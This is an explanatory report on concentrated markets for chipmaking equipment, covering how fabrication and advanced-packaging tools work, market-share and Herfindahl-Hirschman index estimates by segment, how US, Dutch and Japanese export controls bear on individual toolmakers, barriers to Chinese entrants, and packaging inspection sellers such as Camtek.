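# Concentrated markets for chipmaking equipment, and how export controls on one firm shift global shares

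## How AI chips are made and what an export control does

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that fabricates, inspects, packages and tests computer chips. A factory for advanced chips needs dozens of kinds of machine, which the industry calls tools, and some kinds are available at the required quality from only one, two or three firms. Most of those firms are American, Japanese or Dutch. The United States began restricting sales of advanced tools to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed, to slow Chinese progress in chips and AI. Because there are so few sellers, restricting one firm can leave a Chinese chipmaker with no supplier. But if a competitor sells a suitable tool, the chipmaker can buy that instead and keep making chips, and the restricted firm loses the sale.

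### From blank wafer to finished package

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Several countries share the work of making one. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators but owns no factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors, and South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung lead in the memory chips that sit beside them (Kazamuki Markets, *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain*, 2026). A single chip often takes more than 1,000 production steps and crosses borders 70 times or more (Khan, Mann and Peterson, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, 2021).

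Chipmaking starts when a furnace forms a cylinder of silicon, which saws cut into thin discs called wafers. One wafer carries dozens of chips in a grid. The factory, or fab, forms transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, in the silicon. It lays metal wires in insulating layers above the silicon to connect the transistors. A chip may have dozens of layers, and each goes through much the same cycle.

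A deposition tool first coats the wafer with a thin film of the material that will form the layer. Some films are a single atom thick. Another machine, the track, then spreads photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light, over the film. The next step, lithography, does most to determine how small a chip's features can be. A scanner shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The resist becomes soluble where the light hits it, and the track washes those areas away. Shorter wavelengths produce finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use wavelengths of 248 or 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5. An EUV scanner has about 100,000 parts and two kilometres of hosing, and this complexity partly explains why so few firms have tried to build one.

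An etch tool now carves the pattern into the film underneath, using either liquid chemicals or, for the finest features, reactive gases (dry etch). A cleaning tool then strips off the leftover resist. For some layers, the fab uses an ion implanter instead of an etch tool. The implanter drives foreign atoms into the silicon, changing how well each spot conducts electricity, which turns plain silicon into working transistors. Finally, a planarization tool polishes the wafer flat, because a scanner cannot focus properly on an uneven surface. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a wafer goes through this step dozens of times.

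Process control tools check the wafer between these steps without adding anything to the chip. Inspection tools find defects, and metrology tools measure the width, thickness and alignment of features. A fab could in principle run without them for a while, but a flaw in an early layer can ruin everything above it, and a machine that has drifted out of adjustment will repeat its error on every wafer until somebody notices.

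A processor that fetched its data from ordinary memory would spend much of its time waiting. Accelerator makers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through them. A memory maker fabricates these chips on its own lines, with the same kinds of tools as processor makers use, then thins them and bonds them into a stack.

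In conventional packaging, a factory cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip on a frame with wires and seals it in a case. This wiring is too coarse to link a processor with HBM, so accelerators need advanced packaging. Its main form is wafer-level packaging, in which the packaging firm carries out many of the steps on whole wafers. The firm makes the fine wiring between chips with adapted versions of the deposition, lithography, etch and planarization tools used in chipmaking, and uses bonders to join the chips or wafers to each other. Statistical sources define advanced packaging equipment differently. CSET counts only the adapted fabrication tools and puts bonders and testers under other headings. The market research firm TechInsights, which supplies CSET's data, has since 2024 used the name "wafer level packaging" for what CSET calls advanced packaging.

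Test tools check the chips' electrical behaviour, first on the wafer and again in the finished package. One faulty chip in an accelerator package can waste all the good ones beside it, so the makers of these packages test heavily. SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's association, reported that sales of test equipment rose 55% in 2025, and attributed the rise to the demands of AI devices and HBM. Sales of assembly and packaging equipment rose 21%.

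### The largest toolmakers and the size of the market

The same five firms led the industry in 2024 and 2025. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with revenue of $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the world total.

| Firm | Country | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography scanners; the only maker of EUV scanners |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, planarization, ion implantation |
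| Lam Research | United States | Etch, deposition |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Tracks, deposition, etch and cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and metrology |

None of the five firms could equip a fab alone. They compete only where their products overlap, as Applied Materials and Lam do in deposition. A chipmaker that cannot buy a scanner from ASML cannot use a KLA inspection tool instead. A firm's power over buyers therefore depends on its share of a segment, the market for one type of tool, and its share of the whole equipment market is a poor guide to that power.

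World sales of chipmaking equipment were $135.1 billion in 2025, up 15% from $117.1 billion in 2024, according to SEMI. TechInsights puts the 2025 total at $136.2 billion. SEMI's regional figures are based on where the tools are shipped, regardless of who made them. Factories in China bought $49.3 billion, more than a third of SEMI's total, followed by Taiwan with $31.5 billion and South Korea with $25.8 billion. The country under restriction is therefore also the biggest customer, and a toolmaker that loses access to it could lose a lot of sales.

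Sales have since grown faster, and at this pace a firm can lose market share for years while its revenue rises. Sales reached $40.53 billion in the second quarter of 2026. On 3 December, SEMI (2026) announced that third-quarter sales had risen 45% from a year earlier. They came to $48.84 billion, the third quarterly record in a row, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). In July, SEMI (2026) had forecast $165.9 billion for all of 2026: $143.9 billion for wafer fab equipment, $15.3 billion for test and $6.7 billion for assembly and packaging. The first three quarters add up to about $126 billion, so a fourth quarter of just over $40 billion would beat that forecast. KLA expects spending on wafer fab equipment to pass $200 billion in 2027, as Chen (2026) reports in *KLA*, while in July SEMI did not expect it to reach that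 level until 2028.

### What an export control is

An export control requires a seller to get a licence from its government before sending certain goods or technology to certain destinations. The government may grant the licence, so a control is not always a ban. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, decides on licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, including chips and chipmaking tools. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts the American rules by what triggers the need for a licence.

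An export control can apply to a specific item. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical properties and gives each entry a classification number. In October 2022, BIS added entries for advanced chips and for certain tools that make them.

A control can also depend on the end use, so an item that appears on no list may still need a licence if the buyer will use it for a purpose the government wants to prevent. The October 2022 rules applied this to the production of advanced chips, which BIS defined as logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, DRAM memory of 18 nanometres or below and NAND storage of 128 layers or more. (It revised the definition in December 2024 and again a month later.) Under such a rule, the same etch tool can need a licence if it goes to a factory that makes accelerators but not if it goes to one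 that makes simple chips for cars, so the seller has to know what its customer's factory makes.

A licence requirement can also depend on who the buyer is. BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals subject to special licence requirements. It created the list in February 1997 to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the list now extends to anyone whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain that the requirements for some entries cover every item subject to US export regulations, while those for others cover only some items. The most common policy on licence applications is a "presumption of denial". The November 2025 version of the FAQs stated that a listing did not automatically extend to a company's separately incorporated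 subsidiaries, which could allow a listed firm's affiliates to continue buying.

American controls also cover services, which matters for tools because toolmakers install, troubleshoot and repair what they sell. Since October 2022, US citizens and firms have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved are not controlled. The rule therefore affects machines already in Chinese factories as well as new ones. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. The December 2024 version covered foreign tools containing any US-origin chip, and counted chips made with American machines as US-origin. Allen and Goldston conclude that this definition covers effectively every chip on earth.

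BIS uses these instruments together, so a single shipment can need a licence on several grounds. The October 2022 rule combined a control on specified tools with end-use controls on making advanced chips and chipmaking tools, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The December 2024 package added more equipment for HBM and advanced packaging to the restricted list and 140 names to the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

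### What a control "on one firm" can mean

Talk of export controls "on" a company covers three situations, and they have very different effects on the market.

A government can restrict sales to a named buyer. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, is on the US Entity List, so every seller subject to US rules needs a licence to supply it. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA all lose the same customer, and none of them gains on the others. Any gains go to toolmakers outside the reach of the rule. Naura, China's best-known toolmaker, is also on the list, but its listing restricts what it may buy, such as components for its machines, and does not stop it from selling tools to Chinese fabs.

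An export control can also bind one seller and leave its competitors free. The best-known recent example that comes close is Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. The government granted licences in August, but Kazamuki Markets puts H20 revenue under them at only about $60 million, so a licence requirement can end most of a trade without a formal ban. With chipmaking tools, a control more often binds a single seller because of geography. A government can restrict only the firms within its jurisdiction, so if one firm makes a given tool at home and two rivals make it abroad, a rule on all exporters in effect restricts only that firm.

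Finally, a rule that covers a type of tool and names no company may still affect only one, because that company has no rival. The Dutch government has required licences for exports of advanced lithography systems since 1 September 2023. Any Dutch exporter would have to comply, but in practice the rule applies to ASML, the only company in the world that sells EUV scanners. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China has built an EUV prototype, but it has made no chips, and that Chinese plans for the older DUV machines aim at five a year, against ASML's 130. However, Japan's Nikon also makes immersion scanners, the most advanced type of DUV machine, so Dutch licences alone would have left Chinese fabs another possible supplier.

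Losing an EUV order and losing an immersion order look much alike to the restricted firm, but they have opposite effects for the buyer and for a government that wants to limit the buyer's output, because the first can deprive the buyer of the tool while the second may only move the sale to another seller. After the October 2022 controls, an American official told Reuters that they would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined. Some sales have moved. TechInsights notes that Chinese toolmakers benefited in 2025 as foreign suppliers reduced their presence in China. In many cases the effect is in between, because a chipmaker may find a substitute that is slower, less precise or takes two years to get working, so the control reduces its output without stopping it.

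## How concentrated the tool markets are, and why rivals seldom enter

When a government stops one firm from selling a tool, the buyer's options depend on who else makes it, and in most segments few firms do. Wang Zhiyue, secretary-general of China's association of chip equipment makers, says the top three firms in each category of tool hold more than 85% of the world market. That figure is approximate, since in etch, Wang's own example, Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials together hold about 80%. Wang also says that the leader in a category does well, the second firm gets by and the third already struggles, as Peng (2026) reports in *一个品种几十家竞争* ("Dozens competing over one product"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

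### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the leading firm's share of sales. Analysts often add the shares of the next two or three firms, but the sum doesn't show how sales are divided among them. Two firms hold 100% of a market whether they split it 50–50 or 90–10, but buyers are much worse off in the second case if the larger firm stops selling.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. An even split between two firms gives 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, while a 90–10 split gives 8,100 + 100 = 8,200. A hundred equal firms give an HHI of 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classified any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

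Wafer bonders make a good worked example, because two firms sell nearly all of them. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, gives 83% of the market to Austria's EV Group and 13% to Germany's SUSS MicroTec:

83² + 13² = 6,889 + 169 = 7,058

That leaves 4% of the market for everyone else. A single firm holding all of that would add 16 points, so the HHI lies between 7,058 and 7,074. Because the small firms barely affect the result, the HHI can be estimated closely from the leaders' shares, which are often the only ones market researchers publish.

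The bonder figures are old, however. Lin took them from the Supply Chain Explorer, an online database run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), and dates them to around 2021. The Explorer then used ETO's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset*, and according to its documentation, most of the information was current as of 2019.

Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for tracks in 2025, according to Envalith, a Japanese investment research firm. That share alone adds 8,281 points to the index, and the rest of the market can add at most 81. For ion implanters, MarketPublishers' *Global Ion Implantation Equipment for Semiconductors Market Growth 2025-2031* gives Applied Materials 62.65% of 2024 sales and the American firm Axcelis 21.19%. The squares of these shares add up to 4,374, and the rest of the market could raise the index to at most 4,635. The implanter market is therefore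 much less concentrated than the track market, but still far above the American threshold.

The examples above use firms' shares, but published figures often give only countries' shares. Squaring those to calculate the HHI would be a mistake, because it treats all of a country's firms as one company. American firms had 59% of the dry etch market in 2024. One company with that share would contribute 3,481 points to the HHI, but two companies splitting it equally would contribute only 1,741. The lower figure better describes the market for a chipmaker negotiating a price, because Lam and Applied Materials compete for its order. The country's combined share matters more for export controls, because the US government can restrict both companies on the same day. ETO's *Supply Chain Explorer* measures concentration by country for this kind of question. It marks an input most strongly if one country's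 suppliers control more than 75% of the market, and less strongly if it takes two or three countries to reach that level.

### From the whole market to the segments

The chipmaking equipment market as a whole does not look like one that anyone could close. Evertiq (2025), an electronics trade outlet, puts the American share at 47%, Japan's at 26% and the European Union's at 18%. ASML, the largest firm, has about a fifth of world sales, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for the whole market is about 2,000 at most. The index is in effect an average of all firms' percentage shares, weighted by size and multiplied by 100, so it cannot exceed 100 times the largest firm's share.

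Dutch suppliers had 79% of lithography sales in 2024, according to CSET. Their share of all chipmaking equipment sales is lower because that total includes tools that cannot replace a lithography scanner. Similarly, a firm with a few hundred million dollars in sales has a tiny share of the whole market, yet it may be the only source of a tool that a factory needs.

The table runs from the most concentrated segments to the least. Where no recent company shares are available, it gives the shares of countries.

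| Segment | Leading suppliers and their shares | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML 100% | 2025 | TechInsights |
| Tracks | Tokyo Electron 91% | 2025 | Envalith |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML 91%, Nikon 9% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| Wafer bonders and aligners | EV Group 83%, SUSS MicroTec 13% | about 2019–2021 | Lin |
| Testers for linear and discrete chips | Chinese firms 69%, US firms 16% | 2024 | CSET |
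| Ion implanters | Applied Materials 63%, Axcelis 21% | 2024 | MarketPublishers |
| Planarization tools | US firms 60%, with Applied Materials well ahead | 2024 | CSET |
| Dry etch tools | US firms 59%, Japanese 29%, Chinese 11% | 2024 | CSET |
| Dry stripping tools | Chinese-owned firms 35%, Japanese 35% | 2024 | CSET |

The market for dry stripping tools, which use reactive gases to remove leftover photoresist, is the most contested. The leading supplier is Mattson Technology, an American firm with a Chinese owner, followed by Japan's Kokusai. Naura has 7% of the market. Mattson and Naura are both counted in China's 35% share, so Mattson can have no more than 28%. Since no other supplier is larger, the market's HHI cannot be above 2,800.

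National shares also vary within these segments. In 2024, American firms held 61% of the overall deposition market, but 78% of chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react to form a film, and 86% of physical vapour deposition, in which the tool transfers atoms from a solid source. Chinese firms had less than 1% of atomic layer deposition, which builds up the thinnest films, although CSET found that they led in deposition tools for products other than integrated circuits.

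Shares in etch also vary by type of tool. Tokyo Electron had 23% of the dry etch market in 2025. In the older data that Lin uses, the firm led in tools that cut insulating materials, with 60%, but had only a small share in tools that cut conducting ones. It had no sales of tools for etching deep holes through the stacked memory layers of 3D NAND storage chips, a demanding step. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report* describes a new tool for this step, planned for introduction from 2026, that etches 2.5 times as fast as conventional systems. Before then, a memory maker that lost its supplier of these tools could not have turned to Tokyo Electron, despite the firm's share of the overall etch market.

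### How far to trust the figures

Most public figures on these segments start with the toolmakers. The companies report their revenue to TechInsights, CSET's data supplier, which fills gaps with public information and modelling. TechInsights lists financial reports, call transcripts and direct supplier feedback among its sources in *Foundry and Memory to Drive Growth Through 2026* (2026), a note on its forecasts. Its *Semiconductor Chip Market Research Services* advertises share data "reviewed and accepted by major equipment suppliers". The review lets companies correct mistakes, but they also have an interest in how large their shares appear.

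Equipment makers also have an interest in how a market segment is defined. In December 2022, Applied Materials said it was the leading supplier of electron-beam systems for process control, with more than half the market. These systems inspect wafers with electrons instead of light. Castellano (2026) objects in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* that KLA still dominated inspection and metrology as a whole, and that optical inspection was gaining ground at the time. Both statements can be true. For an export control, the useful definition includes every tool that could do the same job in the buyer's factory. If an optical tool can find the same defects, Applied Materials' share of electron-beam sales greatly overstates how much the customer depends on the company.

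CSET and ETO assign each firm to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which can change national shares in a small segment such as dry stripping. Mattson is based in the United States, but its sales count as Chinese in the 2024 figures because the Chinese state-backed investor Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. Lin still lists it as American in the older data. Much of the Chinese share of dry stripping therefore comes from a US-based company whose exports from the United States the US government can restrict, so a Chinese fab could not rely on it as it could on Naura.

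The data also leave out where each sale took place. They can show that a firm has 60% of the world market, but not whether a tenth or half of those sales are in China, and the effect of losing China depends heavily on that fraction. They also exclude machines that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, backs a toolmaker called SiCarrier, and any machines that such a supplier made solely for its parent's factories would not count toward any firm's market share.

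The sources also disagree about the totals. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* values wafer fab equipment at $129 billion in 2025, including service and support. SEMI's total of $135.1 billion is barely higher, although it also covers test and packaging equipment. Evertiq's 18% for the entire European Union is less than the fifth of world sales that TechInsights attributes to ASML alone. TechInsights ranks KLA among the top five firms, while TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that ranks Naura fifth. Differences in definitions, exchange rates and dates could account for much of this. A gap of two or three percentage points between two sources therefore means little, but the difference in concentration between tracks and dry stripping is too large for differences in method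 to explain.

The figures need careful dating because they come from different years. *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* explains that ETO replaced most of the old figures with 2024 data in July 2025 and added the shares of individual companies. Some inputs kept figures from 2019 or 2022. The Explorer now includes 2025 data, which Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) analyse in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*. Even recent shares describe what customers bought last year, and CSET warns against using them to judge what a company is technically able to build.

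### What a new entrant has to get through

Toolmaking is profitable. Tokyo Electron keeps about 45% of its revenue after the direct cost of making its products, and 26% after research and other operating expenses, according to Envalith. Profits like these should attract competitors. But in the United States, mergers have reduced the industry to a few dozen firms, says Gerald Yin, chair of AMEC, China's leading maker of etch tools. Yin estimates that China has 500 to 1,000, but most are small, and state support and the loss of foreign suppliers did much to create them.

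A newcomer has to pay for research before it sells anything, and the cost doesn't depend on how many machines it later sells. Tokyo Electron spent 277.8 billion yen (a little under $2 billion) on research and development across all its products in one year. An established firm can spread such costs over thousands of machines.

A larger segment can support more research. In 2024, chipmakers spent about $18.5 billion on dry etch tools and about $300 million on dry stripping tools. If a new firm won a tenth of the etch market and earned Tokyo Electron's gross margin of 45%, it would have about $830 million a year to pay for research, sales staff and everything else. The same share and margin in stripping would give it $13.5 million.

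The stripping market is less concentrated than the etch market, although this arithmetic alone would suggest the opposite, because a stripping tool is much easier to develop. It has to clear resist off a surface without damaging what lies beneath, while an etch tool must carve the chip's finest features to the right depth and shape, billions of times on each wafer. Naura entered the stripping market in 2024 and took 7% of it that year. That share was worth only about $21 million in sales, but Naura already made etch tools and could draw on the same engineers and customers. Its share of dry etch was smaller, about 5%, but worth about $900 million, three times the entire stripping market.

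The number of suppliers a market can support depends on the cost of developing the tool compared with the revenue available. Even a small market can support several suppliers if the tool is simple, but if it is difficult to develop, the first firm to succeed may remain the only one, since a second would have to spend as much on research for at most half the sales.

Governments can change this calculation by covering the losses. The third phase of China's main state fund for the chip industry is expected to invest more than $47 billion, some of it in toolmakers. Subsidies have brought Chinese firms into nearly every segment, but the market is not big enough for all of them, and many are struggling to make money. Of ten listed Chinese equipment makers, nine increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 14% and 49%, but gross margins mostly did not keep up. Hsiao (2026), in *China's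 chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, concludes that the industry has largely shown it can build the tools, but not yet that it can do so profitably. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* describes dozens of domestic firms offering much the same products for every production step.

The second problem for a rival is that it has to develop its suppliers along with its product. A toolmaker buys many of its most difficult components from specialists, some of which have no competitor either. The German company Zeiss makes all the mirrors and other optics for ASML's EUV scanners. A scanner also needs a light source, a stage that moves the wafer, an alignment system and software, and if any of them falls short, the machine is useless for production.

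Estimates of how long this would take China differ widely. Zeiss said in September 2026 that a Chinese EUV scanner was about 15 years away. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China would have advanced lithography by 2030. iFeng's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, suggests that they were talking about different machines, since Huang never mentioned EUV. It also notes that both companies oppose export controls and have sales to protect, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution.

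Building a working machine may take less time than getting a factory to use it. AMEC says it built the prototype of a 150-tonne tool for making flat-panel displays in 12 months and shipped it to a customer's production line within 18, though no outsider has confirmed this. In chipmaking, qualifying a new etch or deposition tool at a leading-edge fab, from installation to approval for production, normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools*. A tool that etches one perfect wafer in a demonstration can still fail in production, so the chipmaker checks how often it breaks down, how many particles it sheds onto the wafers, whether its results drift and how fast it works over long periods.

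A chipmaker that tries a new supplier's tool bears much of the risk. It gives up factory space and engineers' time, and it may lose wafers that have already gone through hundreds of steps. If an established supplier's tool works, the chipmaker has little reason to try another. Richard Chang, the founder of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has urged Chinese fabs to start with batches of no more than 100 wafers, which would limit the damage from a bad tool. Chinese fabs still choose foreign machines, probably more because a mistake would be expensive than out of the habit Yin complains about.

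Toolmakers also learn from their customers' production lines. Many faults appear only after a machine has run day and night on real products, alongside the factory's other machines. Yin says new systems from even the largest vendors need two to three years of tuning at leading fabs. Incumbents do this work with the most advanced chipmakers and apply what they learn to the next model. A newcomer without such customers improves more slowly, which makes it harder to win them. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) describes the lack of this feedback as the critical barrier for Chinese toolmakers at the advanced end, ahead of any single gap in technology.

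Export controls can weaken this barrier. A Chinese fab that can no longer buy a foreign tool has to work with a domestic supplier, even if its first machines are poor, and this gives the supplier the production experience it lacked. But a toolmaker that works only with Chinese fabs learns from processes that are behind the world's best.

Patents add a legal obstacle, because a competitor has to design around the many details an incumbent has patented, pay for a licence or risk a lawsuit. TrendForce lists commercial concessions in patent disputes among the issues for China's toolmakers. A patent applies only in the countries that granted it, so a Chinese firm may find it easier to sell a disputed design at home than abroad. That would help a Chinese fab replace a missing tool but have little effect on the incumbent's sales in Taiwan or South Korea.

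Finally, a supplier has to service its machines after selling them. Tools run for many years and need spare parts, software updates and engineers who can arrive quickly when something breaks, because an idle machine can hold up a whole production line. A firm with thousands of machines in the field already has engineers and warehouses near every major fab, while a newcomer must pay for a similar network when it has only a few machines to support. Tom's Hardware reports that some of SMIC's foreign tools stand idle because the makers no longer supply parts and repairs on normal terms. The need for service gives a chipmaker in Taiwan a reason to stay with a proven supplier, but the risk of losing that service now gives one in China a reason to avoid American tools.

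These obstacles come one after another, so their delays add up. Even if much of the tuning overlaps with qualification, a firm that starts developing a fairly ordinary etch tool today is unlikely to have it in volume production at a leading fab in less than three or four years.

### Lithography and planarization compared

Chinese makers of lithography scanners and planarization tools sell to the same fabs and receive money from the same government, so comparing them comes close to testing how much it matters how hard a tool is to make. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that in 2025, Chinese firms held 12.6% of the world market for planarization tools and 0.2% of the market for lithography.

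A planarization tool presses the wafer against a rotating pad with a polishing fluid. It needs fine control of pressure and a reliable way to tell when to stop, but CSET considers it less complex than other fabrication tools. Hwatsing Technology accounts for almost all of China's share. The company grew out of research that Tsinghua University began in 2000, and the university's holding company and the city of Tianjin founded it in 2013. SMIC, YMTC and other large Chinese chipmakers now use its machines, which gives it the production experience that newcomers usually lack. Success still took about a decade from the company's founding and two decades from the start of the research. Others have since followed, and according to Peng nearly twenty Chinese firms now make planarization tools, though Wang thinks three to five would be enough.

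Only about ten Chinese firms are working on lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is the only one that has sold scanners in any quantity, and in 2024 it had only 4% of the world market for i-line scanners, an old type that chipmakers use for simple products. Production of more advanced machines has only begun. According to iFeng, a state-owned company in Shanghai started making immersion scanners in July 2026, aims to produce about five this year and about 20 in 2027, and is sending the first ones to SMIC and two other chipmakers for trials. ASML's share price fell by more than 8% at one point on the day the news came out. The machines still have to go through qualification, so the targets are a poor guide to how many usable scanners Chinese fabs will have by the end of 2027.

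SMIC has been testing another Chinese immersion scanner, which resembles a model ASML introduced in 2008. Tom's Hardware judges that China is unlikely to make chips below 10 nanometres entirely with domestic lithography before 2030. For planarization, however, Chinese fabs can already buy tools from a domestic supplier that sells in volume.

### When concentration makes a chokepoint

A market can have a single dominant supplier and still give a government little leverage. Concentration describes how many firms sell a tool now. A chokepoint also requires that buyers need the tool and cannot replace it soon enough, and market shares don't measure either condition.

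Japanese firms had 88% of the market for wafer handlers in the older ETO data, so the HHI was probably several thousand. But the technology is relatively simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make these machines. Those firms could probably expand if Japan stopped exports. Lin reaches a similar view of the market for furnaces that grow silicon crystals, which is highly concentrated but involves equipment of fairly low value and complexity. A high share in such a market may only mean that other firms haven't found it worthwhile to compete.

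China's 69% share of the market for testers of linear and discrete chips, simple components such as voltage regulators and single transistors, probably also belongs in this group. CSET says the technical barriers are lower in test equipment than in fabrication. American firms had 16% of the segment in 2024, so buyers outside China would have other suppliers if Beijing restricted exports.

Rapid thermal processing tools heat a wafer for a very short time. In the older data, Applied Materials, Mattson and Veeco together had 90% of the market. Lin notes that ETO considers the tools a particularly significant chokepoint because several steps in chipmaking depend on them. All three firms are listed as American in the data, but Mattson is Chinese-owned, so the United States controls less of the know-how than the 90% figure suggests.

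Whether a tool is a chokepoint can also depend on what the buyer wants to make. In the older figures, Tokyo Electron and its Japanese competitor Screen made 96% of the tracks that work with DUV and EUV scanners, but firms in Germany, China and South Korea sold less advanced ones. A fab that makes simple chips could switch to those, but one that makes AI processors could not. Similarly, in dry etch, AMEC's tools have worked on TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre production lines, but TSMC used other suppliers for the finest features.

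Dry etch is also a chokepoint that no single firm controls. Several capable companies compete, and if Lam alone had to stop selling to a Chinese fab, Tokyo Electron might take the order. But American and Japanese firms together had 88% of the market in 2024. If both governments refused licences, the fab would depend on AMEC and Naura, and for the most difficult steps it might have no supplier for years. An HHI based on company shares would be the same in both cases.

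## Inspection tools for wafer-level packaging

A Chinese packaging plant that wants foreign machines to inspect its wafers has three main sellers. KLA and Onto Innovation are American, and Camtek is Israeli. If the US government refuses licences to KLA and Onto, the plant can still order from Camtek, provided American and Israeli law allow the sale. The market is small enough that a few large orders can change a seller's share substantially, so any effect of export controls should be easier to see here than in etch or deposition. But published estimates of the market's size differ.

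### What can go wrong when chips are joined

Chips in an advanced package connect through bumps, tiny contacts of solder, copper or gold. The packaging plant forms them across the whole wafer, and when it places another chip on top, every bump has to meet a matching pad. A missing bump, or one too short to reach its pad, breaks the circuit at that point. A bump that is too tall can keep its neighbours from reaching their pads. If a bump is too wide, its solder can flow into the next one and cause a short circuit.

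Faults also occur between and beneath the bumps. Thinned memory wafers crack easily. A slightly misaligned wiring layer can miss the contacts below it. Bonded layers can peel apart or leave small empty pockets called voids. A joint with a crack or a void may still conduct when it leaves the factory and then fail after months of heating and cooling, so an electrical test can't replace inspection.

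A wafer can have so many bumps that checking a sample isn't enough. Camtek's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, describes a new tool called the Hawk that can measure 500 million bumps spaced less than 12 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) apart. At a spacing of 12 microns, each bump takes up 144 square microns, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 490 million. If one bump in ten million is bad, the wafer has about 50 bad bumps, which can ruin 50 chips if each is on a different chip and the design has no spare connections. A plant that checked 1% of the bumps would usually find at most one of the 50.

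A plant can rarely undo a joint once it has bonded the chips. If a single connection between a processor and its memory fails, the plant may have to scrap the processor and every good memory stack beside it. Packaging firms therefore try to use only "known good dice", chips that have passed every check before bonding. Even if each chip in a stack of twelve has a 99% chance of being good, the chance that all twelve are good is only 89% (0.99¹²).

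### How the tools find defects

A typical inspection system has a camera with precision optics, a light source, a table that moves the wafer under the camera, and a computer that processes the images. For flat (2D) inspection, the computer compares each image with the expected pattern to find missing bumps, scratches, dirt and broken wires. The Hawk can detect defects as small as 150 nanometres, about an eightieth of the distance between the bumps it inspects.

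A picture from above doesn't show whether a bump is tall enough. An inspection tool can measure height by triangulation, shining a line of light onto the wafer at a slant and photographing it from directly above. Where the light hits a raised bump, the line shifts sideways. For a bump of height *h* and light arriving at an angle *θ* from the vertical, the shift is *h* × tan *θ*, so at 45 degrees it equals the height. The computer calculates the height of every bump and flags any that are taller or shorter than the rest.

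Visible light can't reveal a void or crack inside the stack because silicon blocks it. Silicon lets much of the infrared spectrum through, so an infrared camera can look through a chip to the bond beneath it. Metal blocks infrared, however, so dense wiring can hide a defect. Other tools monitor the packaging process. Camtek's MicroProf, which it acquired with the German firm FRT in 2023, measures photoresist coatings, the vertical holes that carry connections through a chip, and wafers during thinning and bonding.

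Software then has to decide which differences matter. A speck of dust on an unused part of the wafer is harmless, but a similar mark on a bump may ruin the chip. If the software is too strict, the plant throws away good chips, and if it is too lenient, bad ones go into expensive packages. On Camtek's machines, the customer defines what counts as a defect, and an operator can check the image immediately. Camtek planned to add AI software in 2026 to classify defects automatically.

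### The sellers

Inspection and metrology are Camtek's whole business. Its revenue was $496 million in 2025, and it attributed about half of that to products used in making AI devices. On its third-quarter call, Camtek (2025) put high-performance computing at about 45% of revenue and other advanced packaging at about 25%. If the same split held all year, packaging brought in roughly $350 million. Camtek sells to chipmakers and to the subcontractors that package chips for them, and had more than 3,000 machines installed by the end of 2025. Its largest customer accounted for only 11% of revenue, but 49% came from China.

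Camtek's sales have since grown. Camtek (2026) announced in August that it had received about $600 million in orders since January, for delivery in 2026 and 2027. *נהנים מהגידול בביקוש ל-AI* ("Enjoying the growth in demand for AI"), an article in the Israeli business daily Globes, put third-quarter revenue at $161 million (Habib-Valdhorn, 2026). Camtek expects revenue of about $595 million in 2026 and more than $800 million in 2027, as Habib-Valdhorn had reported in October.

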